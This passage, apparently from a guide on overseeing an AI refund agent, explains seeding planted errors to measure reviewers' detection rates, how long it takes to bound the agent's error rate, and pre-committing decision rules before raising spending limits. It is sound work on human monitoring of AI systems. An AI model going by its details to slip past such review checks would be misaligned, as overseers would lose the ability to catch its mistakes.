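A realistic seeded error might take half an hour to write, so 20 would take ten hours and 100 would take 50. If reviewers caught 60 of 100, the interval for the detection rate would shrink from 39–78% to about 50–69%. That precision matters little at a $50 limit, where the retailer would make the same decision anywhere in the wider range, but it could be worth the 40 extra hours before a move to $1,000. Staff can also reuse old errors with new details if reviewers have not seen them recently. Reviewers may feel tricked if they find out about the planted errors by accident, so the retailer should tell them that it plants errors, but not when.

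Waiting also has drawbacks. Suppose a cautious manager wants the upper bound to fall to 0.1% before she changes anything. With a 60% detection rate, that takes 5,000 checked refunds without a serious error, or 50 weeks at 100 a week. If the supplier replaces the model twice a year, she will never reach her target. Meanwhile, employees keep doing work that the agent might do well, and reviewers get less practice at finding errors as errors become rarer.

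The manager can shorten the wait by having more refunds checked. If reviewers checked all 400 each day, they would reach 5,000 in less than two weeks, with about 83 hours of work, though they would probably tire and catch a smaller share of the errors. Before the trial begins, she should also write down which results would lead her to raise, keep or lower the limit, and the date on which she will decide. Otherwise she may keep asking for another month of data, or stop the trial during the first good week.
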